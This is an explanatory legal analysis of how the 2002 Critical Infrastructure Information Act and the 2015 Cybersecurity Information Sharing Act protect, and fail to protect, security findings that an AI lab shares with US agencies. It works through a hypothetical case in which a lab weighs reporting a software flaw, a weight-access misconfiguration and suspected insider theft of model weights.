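# Legal limits on government use of security information that companies share voluntarily

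## What companies share with the government and what the law can promise them

Companies in the United States regularly tell the federal government about attacks on their computers and weaknesses in software. Much of this sharing is voluntary. Officials want the information because companies see attacks that no agency sees. Companies hesitate because a report of a weakness can embarrass them, lead to a lawsuit or reach a prosecutor. Congress has responded by promising legal protections for the information, mainly in two laws. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 led to a program for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). PCII is material about the security of vital systems that a company submits to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and that DHS accepts as qualifying. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) covers technical information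 about threats and defenses. A stopgap measure keeps the 2015 Act in force until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, now share sensitive discoveries too. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked the labs to pause that work. VandeHei names no sources for the private conversations, but OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that their researchers independently found weaknesses in some of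 the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei does not report what limits, if any, the labs obtained on the government's use of the information.

### What a security assessment of an AI lab looks for

A trained AI model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers. These numbers, called weights, are values that training adjusted until the model performed well. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's basic design and has enough computing power can run the model.

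AI models are worth stealing because they cost far more to develop than to run. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that interviewed 32 experts on the subject, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Both models are old now, but a thief still avoids paying for the data, research and training, and pays only for electricity and chips. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can put the model to uses that the developer would block.

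A security assessment looks systematically for ways a thief could succeed. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes 38 distinct routes of attack and five levels of security against them. RAND's list of urgent measures suggests what assessors check. They count the copies of the weights, identify which systems hold them, and ask how many people can read the files. They also check whether someone with ordinary access to the model could extract the weights through it, and whether the lab has a program to catch disloyal or careless employees. An outside team may also attack the lab as a real adversary would, which is called red-teaming.

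A lab's security depends on its people as much as its machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work from model weights to research secrets, which employees know and can reveal in conversation. Experts consulted for the paper rated human spying and weaknesses in a lab's own staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. An assessment that follows the paper's advice will examine employees' conduct, and some of its results will concern named individuals.

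Each weakness that an assessment brings to light, or each piece of evidence of an intrusion or theft, is a finding.

### Why a lab would hand findings over, and who might receive them

The plainest reason for a lab to share security information is that it needs help. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at their top two levels, which include government-standard vetting of staff and shielded facilities, may be out of reach without government involvement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises and assistance with vetting. A lab probably couldn't make much use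 of such a partnership without disclosing its weaknesses. The government has also been telling labs that they are targets. Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three agencies warned in September 2026 of Chinese "distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

A lab that discovers a flaw in widely used software cannot repair everyone's copy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a clearinghouse to validate software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in July 2026 as Gold Eagle. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches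 AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The order gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

Four bodies are the likeliest recipients of a lab's findings:

- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of DHS that defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs.
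- **The FBI**, part of the Justice Department, investigates computer crime and the theft of trade secrets, and works against foreign spies inside the United States.
- **The NSA**, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks. It also helps secure the systems on which the US military and intelligence agencies depend.
- **CAISI**, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models together with their developers. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its parent institute describes it as industry's primary point of contact for such testing and counts more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026.

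Sharing a finding with only one agency does not keep it from the others. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, according to NIST, and Gold Eagle brings CISA together with the Treasury and Defense departments. This matters more because the NSA has both defensive and offensive roles. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, the agency has experimented with using Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks and has evaluated how well it identifies weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Those experiments involved a model rather than a company's confidential finding, so they are not evidence that the NSA has used shared findings for offense. But knowledge of a software flaw can also serve both purposes, since defenders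 need it to write a patch and attackers need it to break in before the patch arrives.

### Three kinds of promise

The word "protected" covers three different rules, so a company that is told its information will be protected may still misunderstand what it has been offered.

A *disclosure exemption* keeps information from the public, usually by exempting it from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Under FOIA, anyone may request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. *Homeland Security Act of 2002*, a study for Congress (Stevens 2003), explains the two that matter most to companies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and the agency has no discretion to release it.

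A *liability protection* stops lawsuits against a company for sharing information. If a company warns the government about a supplier's equipment and the warning is wrong, the supplier may sue for damages. A customer whose personal details were in the shared files may also sue, and rivals who pool information about threats may worry about antitrust law.

A *use restriction* limits the purposes for which the government itself may use the information. For example, a rule might allow officials to use a report only to repair the weakness it describes, or prohibit regulators from basing a fine on the report.

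A law can keep information secret without limiting how the government uses it. The bill that led to the 2002 law originally provided, in Section 204, only that information volunteered to DHS about infrastructure vulnerabilities "shall not be subject to" FOIA. If a water company had relied on that section and told DHS that an intruder could open its valves through a supplier's remote login, a newspaper that requested the report would have received nothing. But a DHS official could have passed the report to a regulator, who might then have fined the company, or to an intelligence agency, whose analysts might have noticed that a rival country's waterworks used the same login. Neither step would have breached Section 204, because neither releases anything to the public. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets without legal authority, but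 it too restricts only disclosure, and not what an agency may do with a secret that it lawfully holds.

### Where the two laws came from

The 2002 law was part of the act that created DHS after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President George W. Bush's proposal gave the new department the task of assessing weak points in power, water, banking, telecommunications and other vital systems, which required information from their owners. Stevens records what industry representatives told Congress they feared: FOIA requests, lawsuits over equipment problems they had reported before anyone verified them, antitrust claims, state open-records laws, and leaks to competitors. Civil libertarians and advocates of open government replied that a new exemption would hide abuses and that Exemption 4 already gave enough protection. A federal appeals court had indeed held in 1992 that an agency may withhold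 voluntarily submitted information if the company does not customarily release it, but Exemption 4 did not limit lawsuits or how the information could be used. A House committee expanded the bare exemption in Section 204 to add limits on use by officials and in civil suits, with an exception for criminal investigations. The House rejected an amendment to extend the scheme to agencies beyond DHS. Congress adopted the committee's provisions quickly, with little attention to this part of the bill, and Bush signed it on November 25, 2002.

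The 2015 Act addressed a different worry, that neither the government nor any single company could see enough of the attacks under way on computer networks to judge the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), Congress acted after discussing with interested parties what protection they would need before they shared. The debate was mainly about the privacy of people whose data might be swept up and limits on how the government could use what it received. President Barack Obama signed the law in December 2015. Lawyers often shorten its name to CISA 2015, which is easily confused with the agency CISA, as in the law firm WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*. The law contains promises of all three kinds, but it is harder to establish whether they persuaded companies to share. WilmerHale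 reports that DHS shared 12 million unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures with private entities in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. Those figures count what the government sent out, not what companies shared, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the automated system built for the exchange mainly carries indicators from government agencies. Congress has since made some incident reporting compulsory in a separate 2022 law, but sharing under the 2015 Act remains voluntary. The Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence.

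### Three findings from one assessment

Neither law was written with an AI lab's secrets in mind, but a hypothetical case can show how they would apply. An American lab that trains advanced models hires an outside firm to assess its security, and the firm reports three findings. No law or contract obliges the lab to pass any of them on, and its managers must decide whether to.

**Finding A** is a flaw in virtualization software, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines that are supposed to stay sealed off from each other. An attacker who controls one virtual machine can use the flaw to break out and reach the others. The lab did not write the software and cannot fix it. The maker does not know about the flaw, so no patch exists. Many other organizations in the United States and abroad run the same software, and American intelligence is interested in some of the foreign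 ones.

**Finding B** is the lab's own mistake. Someone chose the wrong access setting on the system that stores the weights, so several hundred employees can read files meant for about twenty. The assessors found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The lab can correct the setting in an afternoon, and the correction protects nobody else. A written record of the mistake could still interest a regulator, or a customer to whom the lab had described its security as strict.

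**Finding C** consists of computer logs. They suggest that one employee copied a set of weights to a machine outside the lab, using an account with legitimate access, and was in contact with a buyer in another country. The logs include the employee's name and some of their messages. They do not prove a theft, and the assessors cannot tell whether the buyer received the files.

The lab wants CISA to get Finding A patched, would welcome advice on Finding B, and may need the FBI for Finding C, since no private company can search a suspect's home or pursue a buyer overseas. Other officials might want to use the same findings differently. The NSA might prefer that Finding A stay unpatched for a while, a regulator might treat Finding B as grounds for a penalty, and prosecutors who open a case on Finding C might look into the lab's own conduct.

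## Sharing a finding under the 2015 Act

A lab that wants the 2015 Act's protections has to send the right kind of information, for the right purpose, after removing certain personal details. A lab that skips a step faces no penalty under the Act but doesn't get the Act's protections, although other laws may still offer some.

The official instructions are the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). Congress required the two departments to write the guidance, but it does not have the force of law, and a court could read the Act differently. Congress seems not to have changed the steps for sharing since 2024. The November 2025 extension amended none of the Act's provisions, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025), and the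 current stopgap extended the Act again, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

### Which parts of a finding qualify

The Act covers two categories of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Section 1501 used to define both. Since December 2022 it has referred readers to Section 650 of the same title, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A *cyber threat indicator* is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these, alone or in combination:

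- malicious reconnaissance, such as traffic that probes a network for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability
- a security vulnerability, including odd activity that suggests one exists
- a method of getting a legitimate user to help an attacker unwittingly
- malicious command and control, meaning a way to operate someone else's system remotely without permission
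- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the information taken
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A *security vulnerability* is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls include management and operational safeguards as well as technical ones, so a vulnerability doesn't have to be a bug in code. A *defensive measure* is an action, device, technique or similar measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes anything that damages a system or gives unauthorized access to it without the owner's consent.

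Finding A, the flaw in the virtualization software, easily qualifies as an indicator because it is an attribute of software that lets an attacker defeat the barrier between virtual machines. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give a very similar example, a researcher who reports a technique for breaking into an industrial control system. Working code that demonstrates the attack should also qualify, provided that officials need it to understand the method. A settings change that blocks the attack until a patch arrives would qualify as a defensive measure, but the code would not, because its function is to give unauthorized access.

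Finding B also qualifies, though a lab may not think of a wrong access setting as a vulnerability. The setting weakens the control over who can read the weights, and the definition does not require that anyone has exploited it. The lab's reason for sharing also matters, because the Act covers sharing only for a *cybersecurity purpose*, which Section 650 defines as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability. A lab that asks CISA how to keep the mistake from recurring has that purpose, but a lab that corrected the setting last month and reports it only to look cooperative before the government awards a contract probably does not. In a comparable example from the guidance, a company that publicizes a competitor's security breach to sell its own product is not sharing for a cybersecurity purpose.

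Finding C describes the harm from an incident, which Section 650 defines as an occurrence that jeopardizes information or a system without lawful authority. The employee had legitimate access, but permission to read the weights presumably did not extend to copying them for a foreign buyer. Going by the guidance's examples, the lab could share when the access happened, which servers and files it involved, what left the network and how, and how much the loss cost. It would not need to send the weights. The guidance gives the example of an engineering company that describes the types of files an intruder took.

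It is less clear that the Act covers the raw logs. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice warn that the full contents of a compromised computer's hard drive may fall outside the Act, because much of the material is not needed to describe the threat. They apply the same caution to network logs shared in bulk. The lab should therefore extract the entries that show the copying. It can add some of the employee's normal activity for contrast, since the guidance allows context that helps explain an anomaly.

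The word "necessary" also excludes much of a full assessment report. Such a report might include a plan of the network, an inventory of every copy of the weights, scores against a security standard, notes of interviews with staff, a repair budget and legal advice. Part of the network plan may be needed to explain Finding A. The scores, the budget and the pages about systems that passed do not describe a particular weakness, so the lab cannot count on the Act to protect them if it emails the whole report to CISA. The guidance allows a company to use the PCII program for the same information at the same time, as long as the submission meets that program's conditions.

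Labs may also have trouble with reports of distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers. Under Section 650, an action is not a cybersecurity threat if it "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or a consumer license. Someone who opens ordinary accounts and asks a model millions of questions may have done nothing more than violate those terms. The lab would have a stronger case if it could show that someone used stolen credentials or tried to defeat its access controls. The exclusion mentions only consumer agreements, so it may not cover customers who broke a business contract.

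### Removing personal information

Before sharing an indicator, the lab must review it for personal information, either by hand or with software. Section 1503(d)(2) requires the lab to remove only information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat and that the lab knows to be personal information about a specific individual or to identify one.

The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice interpret information as directly related to a threat if someone needs it to detect, prevent or mitigate that threat. When a company reports a fraudulent email, for example, it normally includes the sender's address and removes the recipients' names. It can often replace a name with a job title. It may include the exact name of a hijacked account if other organizations could not otherwise recognize messages sent from it.

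Finding A should contain little or no personal information. For Finding B, the lab can state that several hundred employees had access and leave out the list. Finding C takes more judgment, because the suspected threat is a person. The lab can probably include the account name, which is needed to trace the copying, and the messages that arrange the transfer. It should remove messages to friends and the names of colleagues who happen to appear in the same logs. It should normally withhold the suspect's personnel file too, because the guidance lists performance reviews and disciplinary records as information that is unlikely to relate directly to a threat.

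According to the guidance, a company that leaves in unrelated details that it knows to be personal loses the Act's liability protection and its other protections. The Act expressly requires companies to review indicators for such details but does not mention defensive measures. The guidance recommends treating both alike, since a defensive measure can contain an indicator. The lab must also use a security control to protect the indicator from unauthorized access, which matters for Finding A because information about an unpatched flaw is valuable to thieves.

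### Choosing a channel

Section 1503(c) of the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) lets a company share indicators with any part of the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This overrides privacy statutes that would otherwise forbid the disclosure.

Liability protection is narrower. Section 1505(b) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing an indicator. If the company shared it with the federal government, the protection applies only if the sharing was consistent with Section 1504(c)(1)(B), which makes a DHS process the government's entry point for indicators that arrive by email, through a web form or over an automated connection.

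CISA runs the process and accepts all three. The automated connection, called Automated Indicator Sharing, carries standardized data fields and passes what it receives to every participating organization, naming the source only if the source agrees. It works well for a list of hostile internet addresses but would be a poor choice for Finding A, because circulating an unpatched flaw so widely could help attackers. An email or a web form gives the same legal protection, and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice require no special wording in either.

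Section 1504(c)(1)(B) makes two exceptions to the rule that indicators should enter through DHS:

- A company may communicate with any federal agency about an indicator that it has already shared, in order to describe the threat or develop a defensive measure.
- A regulated company may communicate with its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat, whether or not it has shared anything before.

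If the lab sends Finding A straight to the NSA or CAISI, it is still sharing under the Act. Both belong to federal departments, and the guidance lists the Defense Department and the FBI among the agencies that a company may approach directly. The disclosure exemption and the use restriction still apply, but the lab loses liability protection, even if the NSA immediately forwards the finding to DHS. If the finding turned out to be wrong and the software's maker sued, the lab would have to defend itself under ordinary law.

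The lab can avoid this by emailing the flaw to CISA first and then discussing it with the NSA or CAISI as an indicator that it has already shared. The exception for regulators would probably not help with CAISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The statute refers only to electronic channels, so a spoken briefing at the NSA arguably does not conflict with the provision. The guidance does not support that argument, and a cautious lab would not rely on it.

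These rules are hard to apply to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. A report that enters it through CISA's email address or web form should count as using the DHS process. A report that enters through the Treasury would lack liability protection unless one of the two exceptions applied or the President had formally made the Treasury an additional entry point. A lab should find out who will receive its report before sending it.

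For Finding A, the lab has the simpler option of telling the software's maker directly. The Act also protects sharing between private companies, so the lab would have liability protection without involving any agency.

For Finding C, the lab may want to call the FBI first. Section 1504(c)(1)(E) leaves companies free to report crimes, and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice advise that such reports generally raise no liability issues. The larger risk is that the Act's limits on government use may not cover the report. Under Section 1507(a), the Act does not limit the government's lawful use of information it receives through other lawful disclosures, even when they duplicate what a company has shared under the Act. If the lab emails log entries to CISA under the Act and separately gives the FBI the same entries as an ordinary crime report, the FBI could argue that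 the Act does not restrict how it uses its own copy. Stating in each message that the lab is sharing under the 2015 Act would not settle the matter, but it would record which rules the lab meant to apply.

Contracts may also limit the Act's protection. Under Section 1507(g), the Act does not amend or supersede agreements between companies. If the license for the virtualization software forbids customers to disclose its flaws, the maker could argue that it may still sue for breach. The lab would answer that Section 1505 bars any lawsuit over the sharing. The text gives some support to both arguments, so the lab's lawyers should read the license before anyone reports the flaw.

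### Marking the finding and attaching conditions

A shared indicator becomes the company's "commercial, financial, and proprietary information" only when the company designates it as such. Section 1504(d)(2) also lets someone else apply the label with the company's written authorization, so the outside assessors could do it for the lab. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, the Act's legislative history indicates that Congress expected agencies to respect such claims when they used and passed on the information. A lab loses nothing by marking its indicators and should do it every time.

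Neither the label nor a condition written into the message lets the lab control what officials do. Section 1503(c)(2) requires a recipient to obey lawful restrictions that the sharer places on an indicator, but only if the recipient is a "non-Federal entity". If the lab shares Finding A with the software's maker "for developing a patch only", the maker must comply, but Section 1503(c)(2) would not bind CISA or the NSA to the same condition.

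An agency could still accept a condition by agreement, since Section 1507(g) also preserves contracts between companies and federal entities. The lab would have to obtain that agreement before it sent the finding, and stating the condition at the top of an email would not create one.

### Where the finding goes next

The Act requires the government to circulate what it receives. Section 1501 names seven "appropriate Federal entities":

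- the Department of Commerce
- the Department of Defense
- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Justice
- the Department of the Treasury
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies

Under Section 1504(a)(3) of the U.S. Code, the government's procedures must ensure that indicators entering through the real-time DHS process reach all seven entities automatically. CISA cannot hold one back on its own. The heads of all seven entities must unanimously agree to any control that delays or modifies an indicator. The control must operate before any of the entities keeps or uses the indicator, and it must affect them all equally. Indicators that reach the government another way must go to the same seven entities as quickly as practicable. Other agencies may receive them too.

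The NSA, the FBI and CAISI are all part of departments on this list. The statute does not guarantee that each of these offices will see every indicator, but it gives the lab no right to exclude any of them. A lab that emails Finding A to CISA therefore cannot count on keeping the flaw from the NSA.

Congress did treat the military differently in deciding who could run an official intake process for companies' reports. The President may designate another of the seven agencies to run an additional process, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and an explanation. Section 1504(c)(2)(B) excludes the Defense Department, expressly including the NSA, from designation. The exclusion does not stop the Defense Department from receiving those reports from DHS, so any protection against misuse has to come from the limits on what agencies may do with a finding once they have it.

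### What the lab gets in return

Section 1504(d)(3) exempts shared indicators from FOIA and from state, tribal and local disclosure laws, and agencies must withhold them "without discretion". CISA would therefore have to refuse a journalist's request for Finding B. But section 1507(n) allows disclosure in a criminal prosecution when another law requires it, so a defendant charged over Finding C might see the log entries.

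Sharing also does not waive any legal privilege or trade secret protection. This matters if the lab commissioned its assessment through its lawyers, because a company that shows a confidential legal document to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it in a later lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read the provision as covering both attorney-client privilege and the protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation. But the provision covers only indicators and defensive measures, so if the lab attaches its lawyers' memo about possible penalties for Finding B, it would need another argument to keep the memo privileged.

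The antitrust exemption in Section 1503(e) applies when private companies exchange threat indicators, or help each other deal with threats, for cybersecurity purposes. It would let several AI labs share information about attempts to steal their model weights. It is irrelevant when one lab reports only to the government, and it does not cover price-fixing or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

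The Act also restricts the use of shared indicators by regulators, which matters most for Finding B.

### The limit on use

The central limit on federal use is in Section 1504(d)(5)(A), which allows federal agencies and their staff to receive, keep and use shared indicators and defensive measures "solely for" five purposes: (1) a cybersecurity purpose; (2) identifying a cybersecurity threat, including its source, or a security vulnerability; (3) responding to or preventing a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm; (4) responding to, investigating or preventing a serious threat to a minor; and (5) preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting crimes that arise from a threat described in (3) or that fall under federal laws on fraud and identity theft, espionage or trade secrets.

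Subparagraph (B) prohibits agencies from disclosing, keeping or using the information for anything that subparagraph (A) does not permit. A procurement official who used Finding B to negotiate a lower price for the lab's services would breach subparagraph (B), because saving money on a contract is not one of the five permitted purposes.

The list applies to everyone in the federal government. An analyst at the NSA may use Finding A for the same purposes as an analyst at CISA, and neither needs the lab's consent. An agency needs only one of the five purposes, but it must also obey any other federal law that governs its work. The Act also requires procedures for audits and for punishing officials who knowingly break the rules.

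Two clauses in Section 1507 complicate the promise. Subsection (j) provides that the Act does not authorize uses beyond those it permits or "modify any existing authority" to make them. Read literally, the second half could preserve an agency's existing powers to use the information in other ways. That reading would leave subparagraph (B) with little to prohibit, so a court would have good reason to reject it. Subsection (c) is more troublesome for a lab worried about the NSA, because it provides that the Act does not affect "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities".

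The permitted purposes are broad. An agency may use Finding A to identify a security vulnerability, and that purpose does not require anyone to repair it. Section 650 defines a cybersecurity purpose as protecting "an information system" without specifying whose, which leaves open whether breaking into a foreign system could count as protecting an American one.

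## Sharing a finding as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Unlike the 2015 Act, the PCII program can protect a whole assessment report and offers protections that don't expire. But a PCII submission must concern critical infrastructure, and DHS must agree that it does. An AI lab may find that hard to show, particularly when the danger is model theft.

Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) contains the program's definitions in Section 671 and its protections in Section 673. The detailed procedure is in a DHS regulation, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, which is Part 29 in the Code of Federal Regulations. CISA republished Part 29 in December 2022 without substantive changes, according to the Federal Register.

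### Making a submission

Under Part 29, information qualifies only if it is submitted to the PCII Program Office, which is part of CISA, or to a designee. Designees are federal employees, at CISA or another agency, to whom the program's manager has delegated some of the office's work. A lab that describes Finding B to its usual contact at CISA, or to a tester from CAISI, has not made a PCII submission unless that person is a designee. The lab could argue that Section 673 protects any properly marked submission to DHS, since the section names no particular office, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

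The lab must include two statements:

- An **express statement** marks the material as voluntarily submitted "in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the 2002 law. If the lab reports by phone, it must follow up in writing within 15 calendar days, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*.
- A **signed certification** gives the submitter's contact details and affirms that the information is not customarily public and that the signer has authority to submit it.

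The lab can send the material by post or through an online portal. The portal accepts up to 100 unclassified files, with a total limit of one gigabyte, according to CISA's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Electronic Submissions Application (eSubs) User Guide* (2024). On the portal, the lab is also asked to describe any pending litigation related to the submission. The outside assessors may submit the report if the lab authorizes them. A government employee may also submit it as the lab's sponsor, but the lab must sign both statements. Unlike the 2015 Act, Part 29 does not require the lab to remove personal information.

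### Validation and refusal

A lab's finding is protected as soon as the office receives a proper submission, because Part 29 presumes that the material is PCII until the office makes a final decision. The office must acknowledge receipt within 30 calendar days. It must review the submission "as soon as practicable", but has no fixed deadline.

If the office validates the submission, it notifies the lab and marks the material as PCII. Part 29 requires other agencies to protect marked material they receive from the program. The program manager can also declare that types of information, such as the results of certain government-run assessments, are protected as soon as the program receives them.

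If the office is inclined to refuse, it must notify the lab, which has 30 calendar days to respond. The lab can withdraw the submission at any time before the final decision. It can also say whether it wants a refused submission returned, destroyed or kept without protection. If the lab doesn't answer, the office returns the material, or destroys it if returning it is impractical. Part 29 has no rule about what officials may do with what they remember from reading the submission.

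After validation, the material can lose its status only if the lab gives up the protection in writing or the office determines that the information was already customarily public when the lab submitted it. Finding A would therefore remain PCII even after the software's maker published a patch and described the flaw.

### Whether an AI lab's findings qualify

Section 650 of the U.S. Code defines *critical infrastructure information* as information that is not customarily public and relates to the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems. This includes information about attacks on those systems, their ability to resist attack, and related operational problems and repairs. The definition expressly includes "security testing", risk evaluations and audits. Part 29 extends protection to material reasonably necessary to explain the information. The network plan, security scores and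 repair budget that may fall outside the 2015 Act could therefore qualify, if the lab's systems count as critical infrastructure or protected systems.

*Critical infrastructure* means physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the United States that their "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating for national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition depends on the harm that would result if the system stopped working. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab's service continues. A hostile state could still badly damage national security by running the stolen model, but the definition does not cover that kind of harm.

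Information about theft can still qualify. The incapacity test determines only whether a system is critical infrastructure. If it is, the information need only relate to the system's security, and Section 650 mentions "compromise" and unauthorized access as well as incapacitation. A report that spies had copied files from a power grid's control system would qualify even if they caused no outage. The lab would therefore have to show that the country would suffer severely if the lab's own systems failed.

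Suppose that hospitals, banks and federal agencies do much of their daily work with the lab's model. A long outage might be debilitating, so there would be a reasonable case for counting the computers that run the model for customers as critical infrastructure. The case would be weaker if those customers could switch to a rival's model within hours. It would be weaker still for computers that only train new models or store unreleased weights, since few people outside the lab would notice if they stopped for a month.

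The lab could also argue that its computers are *protected systems*. Section 671 defines these as services, systems, processes or procedures that directly or indirectly affect "the viability of a facility of critical infrastructure", and adds that the term includes any computer, software program or stored data. This addition probably gives examples of things that can meet the first part of the definition. If it covered every computer and all stored data, including model weights, the first part would have little purpose. The lab would therefore probably need to identify a critical facility that depends on its model, such as a water utility that uses the model to control pumps.

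The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Information technology is one of them, and AI has no sector of its own. CISA's portal requires every submitter to select a sector, so the lab can choose information technology. This choice does not prove that the lab's systems meet the legal definition, since many technology companies run no systems that are essential to the country. Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that the agency has identified about 100 vital infrastructure companies for such talks. If the lab is among them, it could cite its selection as better evidence that its systems qualify.

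Finding A is the most likely of the three to qualify for this protection. If hospitals or power companies rely on the flawed virtualization software, the software is probably a protected system, whether or not the lab is critical infrastructure. The lab should explain in its submission which industries use the software and what an attacker could do to them.

Finding B is a result of security testing, but it concerns only the lab's own storage. The office could reasonably refuse it unless the lab showed that critical facilities rely on the systems involved. The office could refuse Finding C for the same reason, even though it describes a compromise and probably a crime. CISA advises submitters to contact the office before sending anything. The lab could then describe its systems in general terms and ask whether they are likely to qualify.

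### What the lab gets

Section 673(a)(1) of the U.S. Code provides six protections:

- **(A) Public requests.** The information is exempt from FOIA, and so is the identity of the company that submitted it.
- **(B) Private contacts.** Rules against private communication with an official who is deciding a case do not apply to the information.
- **(C) Civil lawsuits.** No agency or third party may use it directly in a civil case without the submitter's written consent, if the company submitted it in good faith.
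- **(D) Federal use.** Federal officials may not use or disclose it for purposes other than those of the 2002 law without the submitter's written consent. The exceptions are criminal investigations and prosecutions, and disclosure to Congress or its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).
- **(E) State and local governments.** If they receive the information, they may not release it under their open-records laws or pass it on without the submitter's written consent. They may use it only to protect critical infrastructure or protected systems, or to pursue a crime.
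- **(F) Privilege.** Submitting the information does not waive trade secret protection or any legal privilege.

Subparagraph (D) is the main use restriction. The purposes it allows include the security of critical infrastructure, "analysis", "warning" and any "other informational purpose". An official could justify many uses under the last three, and neither the statute nor Part 29 limits analysis to defensive work.

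Part 29 bars agencies from using PCII for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the program manager and the submitter consent in writing. That rule was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII*. If the office validated Finding B, a regulator who received it through the program could not use it to fine the lab without the lab's consent.

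In civil lawsuits, the protection covers only direct use of the submission. Part 29 interprets this as use in evidence at trial or in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other. A customer who sued the lab over Finding B could not put the submission before the court, but the restriction might not cover using it as a lead to other evidence.

The 2002 law also lacks the 2015 Act's liability protection. If Finding A turned out to be wrong and the software's maker sued, Section 673 would keep the submission out of evidence but would not require the court to dismiss the case.

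### Who can read a protected finding

CISA may give PCII to any federal employee for one of the permitted purposes, and the lab has no right to choose who reads it or to exclude an agency. But Part 29 does not provide for automatic sharing of PCII the way the 2015 Act does for indicators. The program must also take "appropriate measures" to ensure proper use before it shares anything.

According to CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, officials check that people who register for the program's database need access to it, and users must repeat their training every year. Part 29 calls for background checks where feasible, though CISA may waive them in an emergency. Contractors may see PCII only if their work supports the law's purposes, and their employees must sign nondisclosure agreements. State and local governments normally agree in advance to use every available legal defense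 against disclosure.

Many people could still read a submission. Selected users can search and read what companies send directly to the office, and CISA shares validated submissions through a searchable digital library (CISA, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Management System*, 2021). Before submitting Finding A, a lab should ask whether the office would put details of an unpatched flaw in that library.

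CISA may also use PCII to prepare warnings for companies or the public if it takes steps to conceal the source and any proprietary details. So it could alert the software's maker to Finding A without identifying the lab.

### Information that reaches the government another way

A submission is *voluntary* under Section 671 if DHS did not use legal authority to compel it, even if another agency demanded the same information. If the Commerce Department ordered the lab to report Finding B, the lab could still submit the same report to DHS as PCII. But under Section 673(d), a PCII submission does not satisfy another agency's reporting requirement, so the lab would have to give Commerce a separate copy, which the program would not protect.

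The law also excludes information that a company submits during regulatory proceedings, or as a basis for a license or permit. Part 29 defines a *regulatory proceeding* as one that DHS decides, so a lab that had already given its assessment to another regulator could still bring it to the PCII office. Part 29 also treats information submitted to obtain a federal benefit, such as a DHS grant, as voluntary.

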